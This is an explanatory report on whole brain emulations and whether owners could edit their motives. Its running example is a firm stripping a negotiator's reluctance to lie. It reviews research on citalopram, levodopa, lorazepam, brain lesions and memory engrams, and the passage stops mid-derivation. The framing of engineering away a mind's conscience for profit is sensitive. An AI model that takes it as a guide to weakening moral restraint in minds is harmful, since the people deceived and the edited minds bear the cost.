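# Editing the motives of emulated minds, and the pressure to remove their scruples

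## What is an emulated mind, and what counts as editing its motives?

A whole brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It would have the person's memories, loyalties and moral hesitations, because the model would copy the brain processes that produce them. Nobody has built one yet, but a small number of economists and philosophers have written about what a society with emulations might look like. A recurring worry in their work is that because emulations are software, their owners could edit them, and might try to alter a conscience they found inconvenient.

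### Building one

*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), describes how to emulate a mind. Researchers would first study small units of the brain, which could be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each unit has limited internal states and limited ways of affecting its neighbours, so researchers could hope to learn a rule that gives its next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. They would then take one real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and simulate them all on a computer. If the rules are good enough, the model should respond to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the brain did, even if it misses many details. Hanson thought that such rules must exist because physics is local and finite and brain states survive small disturbances, though the rules might be hard to find.

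The recipe doesn't require a theory of how people think. Hanson compares it to porting software, that is, moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, so long as the programmer understands the language of its code. Here the unit rules are the language and the person is the program. The builders could therefore alter any synapse they liked, but they wouldn't know which synapses make the person honest. Accordingly, Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, allows for only "a limited set of tweaks" to emulated minds. The copy would also have to be very accurate. In his 1994 essay, Hanson expects models with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion to go mad or attempt suicide.

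*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory steps in emulating a brain. Researchers record a living brain's activity, map its wiring after death, build the model, and then give it senses and a virtual or robotic body. The mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, image the sections, usually with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from one section to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

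The same authors distinguish emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A simulation only has to give the right outputs, while an emulation gives them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood episode that the diary omits, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

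A motivational edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's simulated brain, made to alter what it wants or will refuse to do. An emulation should contain something that corresponds to the original person's serotonin, so research on drugs and brain injury might help guide such edits. Someone could retrain the diary model to write crueller entries, but that research would be no guide because nothing in the model corresponds to the diarist's serotonin.

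### Copies, saved states, resets and speed

An emulated brain is a program, so its state is data. Hanson supposed that emulation hardware would let operators read and write this state cheaply. If an operator writes a stored snapshot, or saved state, into a second machine, there are two minds, identical at that moment, which drift apart as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one scanned person, or from one saved state, form a lineage. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes. He also estimates that the cost of running an emulation would stay roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through a year in under nine hours.

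A reset replaces a running emulation with a fresh copy of an earlier saved state. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon first described how people could use resets to stay productive, by saving themselves at a moment of peak productivity and rebooting when the feeling passes. Salamon then remarked that Big Brother could also use resets to hold a person's goals in place. An emulation that returns to its Monday morning state every evening can't grow disillusioned with its employer, but it also can't keep what it learns on the job.

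Emulated minds also allow a kind of experiment that no psychologist has ever run. A person who is offered a bribe twice remembers the first offer when the second one comes. With a saved state of an emulated mind, an experimenter could start many copies from the same instant, change one thing in half of them, and offer each copy the bribe once. Any difference between the two halves, beyond chance variation, would come from the change.

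### Four ways to get a negotiator who will bluff

Suppose a firm wants a negotiator who will falsely tell a supplier that a rival has quoted a lower price. Its current negotiator, an emulation that is good at everything else, refuses to do this.

An emulation starts with its donor's values, so the firm could pay to scan a living person who already bluffs without discomfort, perhaps a poker player. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, also recommend selecting donors by their values, but they want the first donor to be someone who avoids conflict, cares about the welfare of all people and has little interest in power. Hanson, by contrast, expected investors to lend to capable people with "extreme and pliable values".

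The firm could instead choose which copies to multiply. Some emulations already for hire, or some copies of its own negotiator whose experiences have diverged, will bluff more readily than others. The firm starts more copies of those and fewer of the rest, which changes the workforce without changing any individual mind. Hanson thought this could go so far that, if scanning stayed expensive, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job.

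Training is the familiar way to change motives. The firm puts its reluctant negotiator through months of practice deals, praises its successful bluffs, and surrounds it with colleagues who treat bluffing as a normal part of negotiating. This costs much less per worker than training people does, because the firm can train one emulation, save its state and start a million copies from it.

Editing changes the simulated brain directly. Technicians take a saved state of the negotiator and dampen its response to some brain chemical, or weaken its memory of a childhood lie that ended badly. They run the altered copy through the same negotiation as an unaltered one, and keep the change if the altered copy bluffs and can still do the rest of the job. Hanson described a similar method in 1994, which combined "crude modification techniques", such as the equivalent of neuroactive drugs, with reruns from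 identical starting points.

Training and editing both change the brain, as every lasting memory does. Training works through the senses and the mind's own learning, and the trainee can notice the pressure and argue with it, whereas an edit bypasses all of that. A simulated drug is therefore an edit, while torture, which Hanson mentions alongside drugs, is a brutal form of training. A reset alone is neither, because it restores a mind that already existed. A copying error that made the negotiator callous wouldn't be an edit, because nobody intended it. A firm that tries fifty edits and makes many copies of the best result is both editing and selecting.

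This report focuses on editing from here on, but the other routes matter when they would get an owner the same negotiator for less money, which could happen often. Hanson did not advocate the crude techniques and suspected that nobody would need them, because ordinary human values are already varied and flexible enough to meet the demand. If he is right, the firm would hire the poker player instead of editing its present negotiator. The firm has the most reason to edit when no suitable person exists, or when it wants to keep everything its negotiator knows and remove only the reluctance.

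### Scruples, docility and ruthlessness

A scruple is a disposition to refuse or hesitate to do something because it seems wrong, even when doing it would be advantageous. The negotiator who won't invent a rival quotation because lying seems wrong has a scruple. A negotiator who holds back only for fear that the supplier will check is merely prudent, and the firm could change that negotiator's mind by reducing the risk of getting caught.

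Docility is readiness to obey an owner or employer without resistance. Ruthlessness is readiness to harm or deceive others whenever that serves the goal at hand. Ordinary people can have either trait without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because a bad master might want both. An obedient clerk may work late without complaint but be miserable at the thought of hurting anyone. A ruthless trader may obey nobody and lie to the firm as readily as to its clients.

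The firm with the reluctant negotiator would have to decide which of these it wanted. If an edit made the negotiator ruthless, it would bluff suppliers, but the firm would have no particular reason to trust its expense claims. An edit that made it docile might leave its scruple about lying intact but cause it to obey direct orders anyway, so that it bluffed only when told to. The supplier would hear the same lie in both cases. A narrower edit that removed only the scruple about bluffing would make the negotiator neither ruthless nor docile, but it is far from clear whether anyone could make an edit that precise.

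### How far the science has got

Models of even small nervous systems still fall short of emulation. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. One of the most complete models, BAAIWorm, represents 136 of those neurons in fine detail inside a simulated body with 96 muscles. It reproduces little beyond the worm's zigzag crawl in response to a chemical. Real worms also make more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that act over seconds to hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm accounts for them.

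Fruit fly research is further along, because two connectomes now cover a fly's whole brain and nerve cord. The usual models give every neuron the same simple rule:

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g$$

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v*₀ its resting value of −52 millivolts, *g* the input it is receiving and *τ* a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and leakage pulls it back towards rest. When the voltage passes a threshold of −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike from an excitatory neuron raises *g*, and each spike from an inhibitory neuron lowers it, by a fixed weight times the number of synapses in that connection. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what a connectome cannot supply to such a rule, including the true strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. The standard rule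 holds the threshold and the weight fixed, but a neuromodulator (a brain chemical such as serotonin or dopamine that changes how strongly many neurons respond) might be modelled as a shift in either one across whole populations of cells.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran 172,433 of these neurons in a simulated body. The fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in its arenas, against 18 per cent when they shuffled the wiring. They list "no neuromodulation" among the model's assumptions, but in one experiment they imposed a dopamine-like signal from outside, which weakened one class of synapse in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. All 20 simulated flies had reached the odour before the signal, but afterwards they turned away from it and none reached it.

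That is about as near as anyone has come to a motivational edit in a brain model, but the change in behaviour depended on a steering rule that the researchers wrote by hand. The rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and multiplies the difference by a single number from the network, the balance between neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance. The imposed signal moved that number from 1.41 to −0.33, and the change of sign reversed the direction in which the rule steered the fly. When Minnick and colleagues based the rule on the neurons' total activity instead, all 20 flies still went to the odour under the same signal. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the navigation set-up and found that the fly did no better than a random walk with the steering rule switched off. With the rule on and the number fixed, a fly with shuffled wiring navigated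 as well as an intact one.

Muñoz Arias also ran both connectomes in simulated bodies to test walking and flight. The wiring produced some real functions, such as extending the proboscis in response to sugar and pushing back when a leg was pushed, but not coordinated walking on six legs or stable flight. The missing neuromodulators are one possible reason. Others are missing electrical synapses, unknown synaptic strengths and errors in the simulated body. Claims of a finished fly should therefore be discounted somewhat. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced a complete fly brain emulation driving a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the published brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the part joining it to the body. Mineault wrote in September, about a later wave of fly demonstrations,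 that "we have not uploaded flies".

Larger models are larger mainly in their number of neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders used databases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy the brain of any particular mouse. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre. A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has run a network with about 20 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny's objection that simulations the size of a brain are not simulations of the brain.

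Forecasts vary, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that fully mapping a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million, and that a running human brain is a few decades away. Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. AI has advanced much faster than that, so every economic argument about emulations must now also assume that somebody will still want to hire them.

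The gaps in research on neuromodulators are much the same for every species. Zanichelli and colleagues find that models still largely omit them, that recording them at scale is even harder than recording electrical activity, and that nobody knows how many of them a faithful emulation would need. Yet a firm would probably begin its edits with brain chemistry, since drugs already change people's moods without anyone tracing a circuit. For now, the only evidence on how such changes affect a conscience comes from living brains.

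## Could changing brain chemistry or damping emotion weaken a conscience?

Most neurons signal to particular partners, but those that release neuromodulators reach cells across wide areas of the brain. Gain is how steeply a cell's response changes with its input. A neuromodulator that lowers gain acts like turning down the contrast on a screen, which leaves the picture in place but makes light and dark harder to tell apart. It doesn't specifically make cells ignore lies.

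A toy model makes this more exact. Let *x* be the strength of a signal that an act would harm somebody, and let *r* be the response, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the neurons that make a person hesitate:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x-\theta)}}$$

Here *g* is the gain and *θ* is the threshold, the signal strength at which the response is half its maximum. Suppose *θ* is 1, and the reluctant negotiator gets a harm signal of 1.5 from inventing a rival quotation and 0.5 from an innocent remark about delivery dates. At a gain of 4, the responses are 0.88 to the lie and 0.12 to the remark. If technicians cut the gain to 1, they become 0.62 and 0.38.

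The negotiator still has its rule against lying and could recite it as well as before. The edit has only made it worse at telling harm from no harm. If *r* is the chance of balking, it now balks less often at the lie but about three times as often at harmless remarks, and the firm might well prefer the old version. Raising the threshold *θ* to 2, with the gain back at 4, would suit the firm better, because the response to the lie then falls to 0.12 and the response to the remark falls almost to zero.

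Real brains are much messier than this equation. Many populations of cells contribute to a hesitation, one chemical can act on them through several kinds of receptor, and nobody has found a single number in the brain that represents harm. The equation is useful mainly as a reminder that a chemical edit could produce confusion as easily as indifference. Finding out which is more likely requires looking at how people behave when their brain chemistry is changed.

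### Drugs and the price of pain

In the most careful experiment of this kind, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), 89 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that keeps serotonin between neurons for longer. Another 86 took either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The volunteer always received the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in half the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out with real money and real shocks.

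Crockett and colleagues described each person's choices with an equation. Leaving out a term for people's greater sensitivity to losses, it is:

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

Δ*V* is the value of switching to the other option, Δ*m* the extra money it brings and Δ*s* the extra shocks. The number *κ* measures aversion to harm. Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny, and someone with a *κ* close to 1 would pay a great deal to prevent one. The break-even price of a shock is *κ*/(1−*κ*). The researchers turned values into choices with the same S-shaped curve as the toy model, using *γ* as the gain. Choices would become more haphazard if *γ* fell and consistently more callous if *κ* fell.

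The reported drug effects are on *κ*. Citalopram raised the average price of a shock to a stranger from 44p to 73p, and of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p. Over the experiment, people on the drug chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than people on placebo. The drug didn't change their pain thresholds, and they couldn't tell whether they had taken it. So it seems to have raised the price people put on pain, whereas the toy model's edit would have blurred the pain. A change of gain could still be the cause, because a stronger response from the cells that react to a prospect of pain would also look like a higher *κ* in people's behaviour.

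Citalopram pushes people towards more scruple, so it is of little use to a firm that wants its negotiator to bluff. Researchers have also tested the opposite change by temporarily lowering people's serotonin. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reviews experiments in which people with lowered serotonin cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People with lowered serotonin also rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The reduced cooperation might suit the firm, but giving up money to punish the other player would make someone a worse negotiator. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 175 samples, with more than 6,500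 people in all, which found a reliable link between low serotonin and aggression but couldn't explain why the results varied so much between studies.

Levodopa looks closer to what the firm wants. People on placebo demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, and levodopa removed most of that difference. Volunteers on levodopa chose an average of ten more shocks for the stranger than those on placebo did. But this is weaker evidence than the citalopram result. The effect on the difference between self and stranger only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and levodopa didn't significantly change people's aversion to harming strangers on its own. Crockett and colleagues also directly compared the two drugs' effects on the extra concern for strangers and found no significant difference.

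That extra concern is fairly fragile. It reappeared in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, where people imagining the same kind of choice picked the less painful option 46 per cent of the time when the shocks would go to a stranger and 37 per cent when the shocks would go to themselves. But it almost disappeared in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) when people chose between losses of money instead of gains. If rewording a payment can reduce this concern as levodopa does, a firm might reduce it in its negotiator by changing how it pays them.

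Levodopa and citalopram don't act only on moral choices. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, an experiment with 90 volunteers, both drugs changed ordinary learning from reward and punishment. After levodopa, people's learning of when to act depended less on whether they were pursuing a reward or avoiding a penalty. An emulation given the equivalent of levodopa might therefore learn differently from its good and bad deals, whatever happened to its scruples.

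The effect also depends on who takes the drug. Crockett and other colleagues had already tested citalopram on hypothetical dilemmas in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), comparing it with a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline. Citalopram made people less willing to kill one person to save several, but only when the killing was emotionally vivid, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. Nearly all the effect came from people who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. Similarly, an edit that a firm perfected on one lineage of emulated minds could have no effect on another.

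Many patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and some develop impulse-control disorders such as compulsive gambling. Martinez, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, summarise research that links low dopamine activity to patients who deceive less than healthy people do, and high activity to patients who deceive more and often have impulse-control disorders. If dopamine causes these differences, raising it might make the firm's negotiator more willing to bluff but also prone to gambling. The link may not be causal, since the patients' disease and treatment also differ in other ways.

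### Taking away fear

An owner might target an emotion instead of a chemical. Fear is the easiest to study, because doctors already prescribe drugs that reduce it. Lorazepam, a common treatment for anxiety, strengthens the effect of GABA, a transmitter that quiets neurons. In a 2013 experiment, Adam Perkins and others found that the drug made people more willing to endorse direct harm in moral dilemmas, and concluded that it increased ruthlessness.

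Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, repeated the test with 41 healthy volunteers, who each took a low dose of lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. In dilemmas where the volunteers would have to harm someone with their own hands, the drug raised their acceptance of harm from 34 to 40 per cent. In a second experiment, 31 people judged whether the act in each dilemma would be permissible for them and whether it would be permissible for somebody else. On placebo, they accepted harm in 40 per cent of cases when they would do it themselves and 51 per cent when someone else would. Lorazepam raised the first figure to 48 per cent and barely changed the second.

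A scruple includes a reluctance to act as well as an opinion about what is permissible. The volunteers' special reluctance to do the harm themselves shrank, while their opinions about other people hardly changed. An edit modelled on lorazepam might make the negotiator a little readier to bluff but still as disapproving as ever of colleagues who do.

"Ruthlessness" is probably too strong a word for this, and Martinez and colleagues decline to use it. In every dilemma the harm would save more people than it hurt, so someone who accepts it may care more about the total number of lives, not less about the victim. The figures are also noisy. For dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, acceptance on the drug fell from 64 to 48 per cent in the first experiment, but in the second it rose from 44 to 61 per cent when people were judging their own acts. Neither change was statistically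 significant. With only five such dilemmas per session, swings of that size can easily arise by chance, and the main results are smaller.

The larger 2025 experiment by Martinez and colleagues found no significant effect. Eighty-one volunteers took the same dose of lorazepam and, on another day, a placebo. They rated how blameworthy or praiseworthy people were in short animations, filled in a questionnaire about their sensitivity to injustice, and sorted moral and immoral scenes alongside pleasant and unpleasant words as fast as they could. None of these tasks asked people what they would do themselves, which is where the 2024 experiment found its effect, so this isn't quite a failed replication. The researchers also report that people with the strongest automatic moral associations on placebo showed the most weakening on lorazepam, and they take this as a sign that the drug's effect varies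 from person to person. I'm wary of that interpretation because a noisy test would give the same pattern without any drug, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme the second time.

Less fear could also make an emulation somewhat less obedient to its owner. Chen, Martínez and colleagues note in *The anti-anxiety drug lorazepam changes implicit behaviors but not explicit evaluations* that anxious people tend to comply more under social pressure. A calmer negotiator might find it slightly easier both to lie to a supplier and to refuse its manager.

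Propranolol's effects are evidence against the simple idea that damping emotion weakens conscience. The drug blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, slows the heart and lowers arousal, yet people who took it became less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, according to the 2024 paper by Martinez and colleagues. Lorazepam also calms people down, but it seems to move moral choices in the opposite direction.

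### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries can have larger effects than a single pill. People with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, often lose much of their capacity for guilt, embarrassment and compassion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 written scenarios to six such patients, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The six were injured as adults, and their intelligence was generally intact. Earlier research suggests that patients like them still know the ordinary social and moral rules.

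On most scenarios the six patients answered like everyone else. They differed on 13 "high-conflict" dilemmas, in which a person could prevent something worse only by doing something dreadful at close quarters, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. Their odds of endorsing the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group, enough to raise an even chance of saying yes to about 82 per cent. On eight "low-conflict" scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of caring for it, all six rejected the act every time.

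Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they knew, one forbidding harm to people and another favouring saving as many as possible. When only the first rule applies, people can follow it without emotion. When the two conflict, most people's horror at the act decides which rule they follow, but the patients felt little horror.

If that is right, an edit that imitated this injury might not make the emulation willing to bluff for the firm. Nobody's life depends on the supplier believing in a rival quotation, so little besides profit would weigh against the rule against lying. The edit would be more dangerous in an emulation whose employer could present each harm as necessary for a greater good.

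Six patients are very few, but *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* lists two other lesion studies with the same result. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review, adds that such patients decide these dilemmas faster than other people and tend to judge acts by their outcomes, neglecting intentions. The reason is more disputed. On the popular dual-process account, a quick emotional reaction competes with slower reasoning about consequences, and the injury removes the emotional reaction. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of that account, recounts the objection that the damage seems to have included an area the account credits with choices for the greater good, in which case the patients should have made fewer of them.

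People may stop refusing to do plainly selfish harm after a more extensive loss. A systematic review, *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026), includes a comparison of 19 healthy people with 13 people who had the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, which erodes the frontal lobes. The patients accepted more harm even in low-conflict dilemmas, and those choices were associated with thinner grey matter in the ventromedial region. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this region before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists correction. People injured as adults, by contrast, have already learned the rules with the help of working emotions. Emulations copied from adults would have too, so damping their emotions should resemble the adult injury more than the childhood one.

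All of this concerns what people say about imaginary cases. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) measured effort instead. Twenty-five patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people squeezed a handgrip to earn credits worth real money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but roughly a quarter less for the stranger.

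The effect depended heavily on where the damage was. Patients with injuries near the midline helped the stranger less, while those with injuries a little further to the side helped more than patients with damage elsewhere. An owner who damped the whole region might get both effects at once. A patient who won't work hard for a stranger isn't necessarily willing to hurt one, so even the midline result is evidence of lost generosity more than of ruthlessness.

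Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, found no loss of interest in other people's feelings among patients with this damage. On each of 40 trials, people chose whether to think about the feelings of a refugee child in a photograph or to describe the child's appearance. The thirteen ventromedial patients chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for patients with damage elsewhere and 37 per cent for healthy people. The groups were small and the task was artificial, but these patients seem willing to attend to someone's feelings when offered the choice. They may instead have trouble reading those feelings correctly, or acting on them when nobody has raised the subject.

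Damage to other parts of the brain can have the opposite effect, so removing brain tissue doesn't reliably make a person more callous. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with injuries to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, rejected sacrificing one person to save many more often than healthy people did. The patients also showed more emotional arousal while deciding.

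### Guilt, empathy and psychopathy

No drug reduces guilt the way lorazepam reduces anxiety, and the nearest evidence comes from a hormone that increases guilt. In *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024), oxytocin made people feel more guilt and shame about harming someone deliberately, though not by accident, and made them less willing to endorse deliberate harm for any reason. An edit that lowered guilt might raise that willingness, but the experiment didn't lower anyone's guilt, and decreasing a signal in the brain doesn't always have the opposite effect of increasing it.

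The evidence on empathic distress, the discomfort of seeing someone else suffer, is mostly correlational. Siegel and Crockett describe a study in which people whose bodies reacted most strongly to staged violence were the least likely to endorse killing one person to save many. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* finds that people who have trouble identifying their own feelings are more accepting of such killing, and attributes this to weaker concern for the victim.

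Damping every emotion at once would be a cruder edit, and its effects are harder to predict. Siegel and Crockett report that disgust makes people less willing to endorse harm while anger makes them more willing, so a negotiator without either would lose one influence against harm and one towards it. They also describe an experiment in which unpleasant emotions made people more likely to say that harming one person to save many was not permissible. But when the experimenters asked whether it was permissible *not* to harm the one, the same emotions again made people more likely to say no, which this time meant favouring the harm. Some of what looks like conscience in these studies may therefore be a general tendency to reject whatever is proposed. Removing that tendency would make a negotiator bolder, but perhaps no less moral once it had time to think.

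People with psychopathy are the obvious comparison because they show unusually little guilt or concern for others, though they can usually say which acts are wrong. Scheffer and colleagues describe research in which psychopathic offenders showed empathy only when encouraged to, which suggests that they are able to empathize but seldom do. Fear seems to matter too. The 2024 paper by Martinez and colleagues cites a finding that psychopaths with low anxiety endorsed direct harm more often than anxious psychopaths or other people did. This is a correlation, and the low-anxiety group may have differed in other ways.

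An owner hoping to create a calm, calculating villain this way would probably be disappointed. Crockett and colleagues note that people with psychopathy respond weakly to their own punishment. People who don't much mind being punished are also slow to learn from it. Ventromedial damage, whose effects some neurologists have called "pseudopsychopathy", causes the same problem. Scheffer and colleagues describe a patient known as EVR, who was a happily married father and community leader until surgeons removed a tumour and the surrounding tissue. He kept his intelligence but lost his respect for social conventions, and his personality changed profoundly. Patients like him also tend to do badly on laboratory tests of decision-making, such as card games in which the decks that pay best at first lose money in the end.

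The fear and guilt that stop the firm's negotiator from lying also make it notice that a supplier has grown suspicious, or that a profitable deal will cost more later. If the firm removed the scruple by removing these emotions, it would also lose some of the negotiator's judgment.

### What an emulation would make easier

Several obstacles in these experiments come from giving a drug to a living body. Two volunteers dropped out of the citalopram study because of side effects. Everyone took the same dose, so lighter people got more of it for their weight, and the drug changed their choices more. A swallowed pill also reaches the whole brain, including many areas unrelated to the question.

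Technicians could alter an emulation's response to serotonin in only one small patch of the ventromedial cortex. They would probably need that precision, because the midline and the neighbouring tissue behaved so differently in the study by Lockwood and colleagues. The closest doctors come to this today is electrical stimulation. Surgeons can implant electrodes deep in the brain to treat diseases such as Parkinson's, and can turn the current down or off, though it spreads to nearby tissue. Stimulation can also affect moral behaviour. *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain* (2026), an editorial, cites experiments in which changing the activity of the upper outer part of the frontal lobes altered people's resistance to bribes.

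A simulated edit need not cause nausea or strain the liver. Technicians would not have to wait three hours for a drug to be absorbed, as the citalopram volunteers did, or leave two weeks between sessions for it to clear, as the 2025 lorazepam study did. They could switch the edit on for a single phone call and off again at the end.

Switching the edit off would not erase the negotiator's memory of the call. It might be appalled at what it had said, or it might have learned that bluffing works and hardly feels bad, and carry that lesson into the next call with its old chemistry restored. After enough calls, the edit would become a form of training. Only a reset would remove the memory, and it would also remove everything else from the call.

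### What would not carry over

Citalopram blocks the proteins that take serotonin back into the cell that released it. An emulation could respond to a simulated dose only if its builders had modelled those proteins, or at least chosen numbers to represent their effect. The fly models described earlier have a fixed weight for each connection and nothing for the drug to block. Someone editing such an emulation would have to adjust the weights by hand, and the human drug studies would give at most a hint about which ones to change.

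Most of these studies also measured people a few hours after one dose, whereas an owner might leave an edit running for subjective years. The brain adapts to drugs, so the long-term effect may differ from the first. Siegel and Crockett report that two weeks of citalopram made people behave less selfishly in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which agrees with the single-dose results. But the 2024 lorazepam paper describes a brain-imaging study in which a course of antidepressants reduced the neural response to other people's pain. An edit that made a negotiator kinder at first could conceivably numb it to others' pain over time.

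Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Age of Em* points out that emulations have "no natural body" and would never fall ill. Lacking a body may also weaken their conscience. Martinez and colleagues discuss the somatic marker hypothesis, that people make moral choices partly by sensing the state of their own bodies, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. They describe experiments in which people heard a recorded heartbeat they believed was their own. Those who heard a fast heartbeat volunteered more for good causes and told fewer selfish lies.

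An emulation would therefore need some substitute for a heartbeat, and its owner would control the substitute. The firm could hold its negotiator's pulse at 60 beats a minute while the negotiator lied, without altering any neurons. This wouldn't be a motivational edit as this report uses the term, but it might have a similar effect. The propranolol result casts doubt on this, because the drug slows the heart yet seems to make people more reluctant to cause harm.

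Hormones raise the same difficulty, since many of them come from glands that a brain scan would not include. Builders would have to choose a level of testosterone, for example, and it isn't clear what effect a given level would have. Arnocky, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave 30 men testosterone on one occasion and a placebo on another, then asked them about moral dilemmas in which harm was either a side effect of saving people or the means of saving them. On testosterone, the men were slightly more accepting of harm as a side effect and slightly less accepting of harm as a means. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but neither change was significant by itself, so an owner who wanted to weaken a scruple could not tell from this study whether to raise or lower testosterone.

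## Would removing memories remove scruples?

A scruple might also depend on something the negotiator remembers. Suppose it bluffed once, three months ago. The supplier cut its price to match the invented quotation, lost money on the contract and laid off forty people. The negotiator heard about the layoffs and has refused to bluff since. If the firm blames this memory for the refusal, it may try to delete it.

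A firm could easily make an emulated negotiator forget about layoffs by resetting it to the last state saved before it heard the news. But if that state was three months old, the negotiator would also lose three months of prices, contacts and practice. Memory pruning means removing or weakening chosen memories while leaving the rest of the mind running, so the negotiator would forget only the layoffs. Pruning is harder because the firm has to find one memory inside a working brain, while a reset only requires a stored file.

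### Finding a single memory

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for the engram of one frightening experience in mice. They gave the mice foot shocks in a test chamber and counted active neurons in 247 brain regions during this training and when mice later recalled it. They judged that 117 of the regions probably held part of the memory. They used light to reactivate the neurons that had fired during training in seven regions not previously shown to hold such a memory, and the mice froze in fear in a harmless chamber. Reactivating several regions together produced stronger recall than reactivating one.

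The same neurons also serve other memories. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, a Japanese team taught mice to fear two tones, five hours apart. According to JST (2018), a Japanese research agency, both memories used the same neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region important for fear, but the signals for each tone reached those neurons from different cells in the auditory cortex. The team used light to weaken only the synapses that carried the first memory. The mice stopped freezing at the first tone but still froze at the second. A technician who deleted the shared neurons would probably have damaged both memories.

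The same experiments show that a mouse's behaviour can be a misleading sign of whether it has lost a memory. A drug that blocks protein synthesis made mice freeze less at a tone, but stimulating the right neurons with light brought the freezing back, so at least part of the memory was still there. The stimulation failed only in mice that had also received a second compound. If an emulation stopped refusing after an edit, its owner would need a similar check before concluding that the memory was gone.

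Technicians working on an emulation would have one great advantage over these researchers, because they could compare saved states. They could start a copy from the moment before the negotiator heard about the layoffs and let it live through the same afternoon without the news. If *w* stands for the strengths of all the synapses, they could then try:

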